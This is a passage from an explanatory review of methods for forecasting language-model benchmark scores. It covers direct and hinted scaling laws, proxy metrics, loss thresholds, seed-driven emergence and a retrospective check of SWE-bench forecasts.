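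Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss on the same pretraining data have the same capabilities, even when nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. They also found that small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that developers choose before training. They could not reliably estimate the scaling law for loss with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Some tasks may therefore appear irregular because the small models were badly tuned.

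### Forecasts that use more information

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, which shares three authors with the 2024 paper, addressed both of that paper's limits. It used written solutions to mathematics problems and backtested its forecasts on the largest Pythia model. Forecasts from compute were reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. A second formula used the probability the model gave to a worked correct solution, and no wrong options. Its fitted constants stayed stable even when the models in the fit had a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. It also needs the target model's probability for the worked solution, which forecasters would have to predict before training.

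Other recent methods differ in what they need and how far researchers have tested them. The Apple paper, from December 2025, predicts accuracy directly from compute, without first predicting loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, from January 2026, trains a neural network to continue a model's accuracy curve. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model follows an expert's solution. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives small models part of the answer and works out how they would do without it.

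| Method | Input | Furthest test | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct compute law | Accuracies of smaller models with the same recipe, above chance | 6.7 times the compute | 1.5, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two-step methods |
| Neural predictor | Accuracies and token-level losses from the first 20% of a run | The other 80%, or up to 5 times the compute | 1.99, against 3.56 for logistic laws |
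| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions and a run's early checkpoints | 18 times the compute | 2.4, against 5.9 from loss and 5.5 from compute |
| Hinted law | Reference solutions and, for the best long-range forecasts, a stronger model | 5,600 times the compute | At most 6.6 (under 3 at 1,000 times the compute, against 13 for a standard law) |

The errors cannot be compared across rows because the tasks and models differ and the last row covers only one target model on one benchmark.

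The direct law is −log(Q) = A / C^α, where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Each time compute grows enough to halve the right-hand side, Q rises to its square root, for example from 10% to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. This produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. The Apple researchers blame the larger errors of two-step methods on mistakes in the loss forecast that carry over into the score forecast.

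The law assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, although an extended version relaxes this, and the fit excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance. The training data also matter. Models trained only on C4 stayed at chance on mathematics and code, and even with a suitable data mixture, the forecast for GSM8K was off by 5.6 points.

The neural predictor was trained on data from 144 training runs of models with up to a billion parameters, and it also worked on Pythia models of up to 12 billion. In the comparison, the logistic laws had the unusual advantage of being given the true future loss, but they could not use the run's own accuracy history. That history accounted for about 90% of the neural predictor's improvement, and token-level losses accounted for the rest. However, the method needs a run already in progress, and the researchers tested it only on classification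 tasks.

Patel and colleagues start from the idea that a model may recognise the next step in an expert's solution before it can solve the problem itself. They feed the model the solution and record measures at each token, such as its uncertainty and whether the expert's token is among its top few predictions. Weighting the tokens in different ways produces 80 candidate metrics, and the researchers choose one for each benchmark by testing them on the early checkpoints.

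For the 18-fold test, they fitted curves to checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B, up to step 80,000 and checked them at step 1.4 million. The proxies beat both loss and compute on only five of ten benchmarks. Their average error was lower because they avoided the largest errors. Their worst was 6.9 points, compared with about 13 for each alternative. That 6.9-point error was on OpenBookQA, where the compute curve was almost exactly right. All the extrapolation took place within single training runs, so it is still unclear whether the method carries over from one model size to another.

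Van Adrichem and colleagues study tasks on which small models score close to zero. They give the model part of a correct solution, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token, and vary the amount of help. Accuracy rises smoothly with help, even in weak models. More help acts much like more compute, so they fit one S-shaped curve relating accuracy to both and use it to predict the accuracy of a larger model with no help.

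This method predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points, using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP. The actual score was 25.9%. The standard curve's prediction was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their own curve to even weaker models, its prediction was off by up to 6.6 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, the median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for the standard curve. Some of that gap arises because the standard curve predicts badly when it has almost no signal to fit. For example, it predicted nearly 100% for one Qwen2.5 model that scored 12%.

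The long-range GSM8K forecasts also depended on favourable conditions. The stronger model was given the full solution and used the same vocabulary as the models being tested. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run at each compute level instead of averaging several, the mean error over different fitting ranges rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Every problem also needs a verified solution with readable reasoning. The researchers expect it to get harder to build benchmarks that meet this requirement and that the best models have not already mastered.

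## Whether these results refute claims of emergence

Ruan and colleagues present their forecasts as evidence against the idea that some abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. The argument goes like this:

1. The apparent jumps are smooth but steep S-shaped curves, which researchers saw at too few points.
2. Researchers can fit those curves to weaker models, and the curves then hold for stronger ones.
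3. The abilities were therefore foreseeable.

The claim about steep curves is convincing for the tasks tested. The claim about weaker models is also true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because the paper's curves predict a model's score from that same model's other scores.

### Steep curves and too few points

Ruan and colleagues point out that the original charts of emergent abilities had very few points. With five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a steep curve is hard to tell from a break. In their Llama-2 formula for two-digit multiplication, for example, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as compute grows about 95-fold, so models trained with 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would score about 0%, 10% and 90%. On a chart, the ability would seem to switch on at the last model, although the curve has no break.

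Pooling 77 models fills in the middle of the curve, but it also changes the horizontal axis, because Ruan and colleagues place each model by its benchmark scores. The smooth curve therefore shows that models get better at multiplication gradually as their general ability improves. It shows gradual improvement with scale only if general ability rises steadily with compute. They found that it does within each model family, most clearly for PC-1. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* repeated the analysis on a different set of models and benchmarks and found that only the first of the top three components clearly rose with compute.

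The method also needs some models that score above chance. Ruan and colleagues report that they could often locate the rise using models that scored only slightly above chance, which is impressive. But if every existing model scores exactly at chance on a task, many different curves fit the data equally well, so we can't tell where the rise will begin.

### Three kinds of prediction

Ruan and colleagues revised their paper in July 2024 to stress that they predict from benchmark scores, not from training compute. Even to check their published formulas on 20 newer models, they first needed those models' benchmark scores.

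Whether this counts as foresight depends on what the forecaster wants to know. If the aim is to estimate an unmeasured score for a model that already exists, observational scaling laws work well. A developer can run a few cheap tests on a finished model and estimate how it will do on an expensive agent benchmark. But by then the developer has already paid for the training run, and the model already has its abilities.

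Another aim is to predict how a larger model in a known family will do, given only its planned compute. This is closest to what Wei and colleagues had in mind, since they defined emergence by what one can extrapolate from smaller models. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores succeeded at this, as did the long-range forecasts from hinted scaling laws. Ruan and colleagues' equations could in principle do it too, by extending a family's line from compute to capabilities and then applying the curve for the task. But their own compute curves for single families worked on one task and failed on another. Small errors also grow where a curve is steep. If a model with Llama-2-7B's compute used it twice as effectively as expected, the multiplication formula would give 62% instead of 46%.

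Performance is hardest to predict for a future model built with a new recipe. A forecaster who knew only the training compute of Phi-1.5, the small model trained partly on synthetic text, would have used the Llama-2 formula to predict about 1% on two-digit multiplication. The same formula gives about 35% when it starts from Phi-1.5's actual benchmark scores. The difference comes from the recipe, and curves fitted to older model families can't be used to predict how good the next recipe will be.

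Ruan and colleagues refute Wei and colleagues' inference that a flat score is unpredictable, because the small models' scores on other tests were already rising and carried useful information. It is much less clear that anyone could have predicted, before training, which model would be the first to multiply.

### Unpredictable scores without a jump

A smooth curve can still be hard to predict, as the multiple-choice results of Schaeffer and colleagues show. The correct option's share of the probability involves no threshold, yet on individual questions it often correlated poorly with compute. Such a score can rise and fall without jumping as rival options lose and gain probability.

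The smoother metrics that the 2023 "mirage" paper recommended, such as the Brier score, can therefore remove sudden jumps without making performance predictable. To predict accuracy, one still has to predict the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options or find a trend in accuracy itself, as the Apple researchers did for whole benchmarks.

### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made an early case that some of the jumps, explained so far as products of measurement, are real. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They looked at how scores on 12 benchmarks varied with pretraining loss instead of with size or compute.

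Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the grading method had caused the flat stretch. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option started to rise at a similar loss to the one at which accuracy did. The Brier score began improving earlier, but they argue that this need not mean the model was getting better at the task. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, which is much better because lower scores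 are better, although neither model does better than chance at picking the answer.

On this basis, Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This improves on definitions based on size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one. But the new definition doesn't make new abilities easier to predict. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text, one way of splitting it into tokens and one architecture. Even when all three stay the same, researchers learn the threshold for an ability only when some model crosses it.

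Their evidence is also weaker for mathematics than for the exams. They graded GSM8K by exact match, which can make steady progress look flat, and they tried continuous metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval. Van Adrichem and colleagues later used hints to forecast GSM8K accuracy from models that scored close to zero without them. So small models with flat GSM8K scores could still show signs of the later ability.

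### Luck between training runs

Newer evidence comes from repeating the same training run many times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Scaling studies usually train only one model at each size, so their charts can't show how much of a jump is due to the seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size (250 for a counting task). At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that had not. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of runs that passed 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

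Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive model sizes, and a developer trains one model at each. The developer has a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, at any of the last three sizes, and a 39% chance of seeing a larger model fail after a smaller one has succeeded. Most developers would therefore see results that look either emergent or erratic, even though the underlying chance of success rises in even steps.

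Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. On the addition task, some runs succeeded with three layers, or with two attention heads (units that work in parallel within a layer), but none succeeded with fewer. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a chart with one run per size would usually put the threshold too high. Runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

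Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so they took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different random resets for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it didn't answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, which is chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better.

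The split in the smaller model also appeared in its loss on MMLU answers (p < 0.001), but the distribution of its general training loss had a single smooth peak. A developer could therefore accurately forecast the general training loss of such a run without knowing which group the model would fall into.

This is good evidence that grading methods don't create every jump. It is weaker evidence about what large models can do, because the networks trained from scratch were tiny and the Qwen experiment mostly tested whether a model relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Ruan and colleagues' results also suggest that luck played a smaller part on their four tasks, since two separate groups of outcomes would probably have left many models far from a single curve. If the pattern holds for large models, a forecaster could estimate the chance that a run succeeds, but couldn't predict the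 result of the one run a developer can afford.

### A forecast for January 2026

A harder test is to publish a forecast for models that nobody has built yet. Pimpale and colleagues did so in February 2025, after backtesting six methods on 38 models. Predicting scores directly from training compute gave an error of 0.119 on a 0-to-1 scale. Predicting PC-1 from a model's release date, and then the score from PC-1, reduced the error to 0.082. The release date is a proxy for everything developers improve over time, including their recipes, so this method works only if progress continues at its earlier pace.

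Pimpale and colleagues then used a two-step method to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from public Python projects. Scores depend partly on the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and edit files. They therefore made one forecast for models with a simple scaffold and another for the best systems.

According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score by the end of 2025 was 80.9%. The closest match for simple scaffolds is a leaderboard on which SWE-bench's developers run every model in the same minimal loop, with only a command line. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on this leaderboard and GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%. Both models were released before January 2026.

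| | Forecast for January 2026 | Actual score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Best systems | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |

The forecast for the best systems was reasonably good. It was about as accurate as human judgment, since the median answer in a survey of 421 forecasters was 88%. *SWE-bench Verified*, from There's AI For That, lists the first score above 87% in April 2026, so the forecast was three or four months too early.

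The forecast for simple scaffolds was poor. Pimpale and colleagues expected a 33-point gap between simple scaffolds and the best systems, but the actual gap was about 4 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 set both scores. The leaderboard's setup may differ from the one they had in mind, and setup can affect scores. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly after it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. But the setup probably doesn't explain the whole error, because even GPT-5 Mini, a much smaller model, scored 59.9% on the developers' leaderboard.

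The gap between forecast and actual performance then grew. Pimpale and colleagues had expected simple scaffolds to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% with the developers' simple scaffold by September 2026, sixteen months earlier. Epoch AI estimated that 5–10% of the problems are faulty, so the model may have scored 97% partly because it had seen some of the solutions in training.

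Models could already solve many of the problems when Pimpale and colleagues made the forecast, so the errors were about the pace of improvement and are not examples of emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from letting models do more computation when answering.

Forecasters can also predict a rapid rise. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025. The best score was 2% when the survey began, rose to 24% with OpenAI's o3 model, and ended the year at 40.7%. The same forecasters were much less accurate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%.

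### How far compute sets the ceiling

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, researchers at Harvard and Stanford set the more modest goal of estimating how high scores get at a given level of pretraining compute, and whether that ceiling moves as training recipes improve. They used about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they evaluated themselves, all of which had been trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below.

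To test whether the curves held over time, they divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve on one period and checked it on the next. On four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. Too many newer models scored above the curve on difficult mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on instruction following.

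The stability on those four benchmarks is limited evidence. The researchers checked each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered, explicitly to avoid extrapolation, so the test doesn't show whether the curve would hold for a larger training run. The periods after the first were also only three months long. The test was lenient too, since across all six benchmarks a flat line that ignored compute missed the target share by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve.

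In a later check covering a longer period, the researchers evaluated 2,400 open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The curves from the leaderboard still lay above the best scores on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the main exception. The researchers estimated that the score the best 13-billion-parameter models could reach on the hardest problems of a standard mathematics benchmark rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Newer models of that size may have trained on more text, but a forecaster who knew only the number of parameters could not have predicted this increase.
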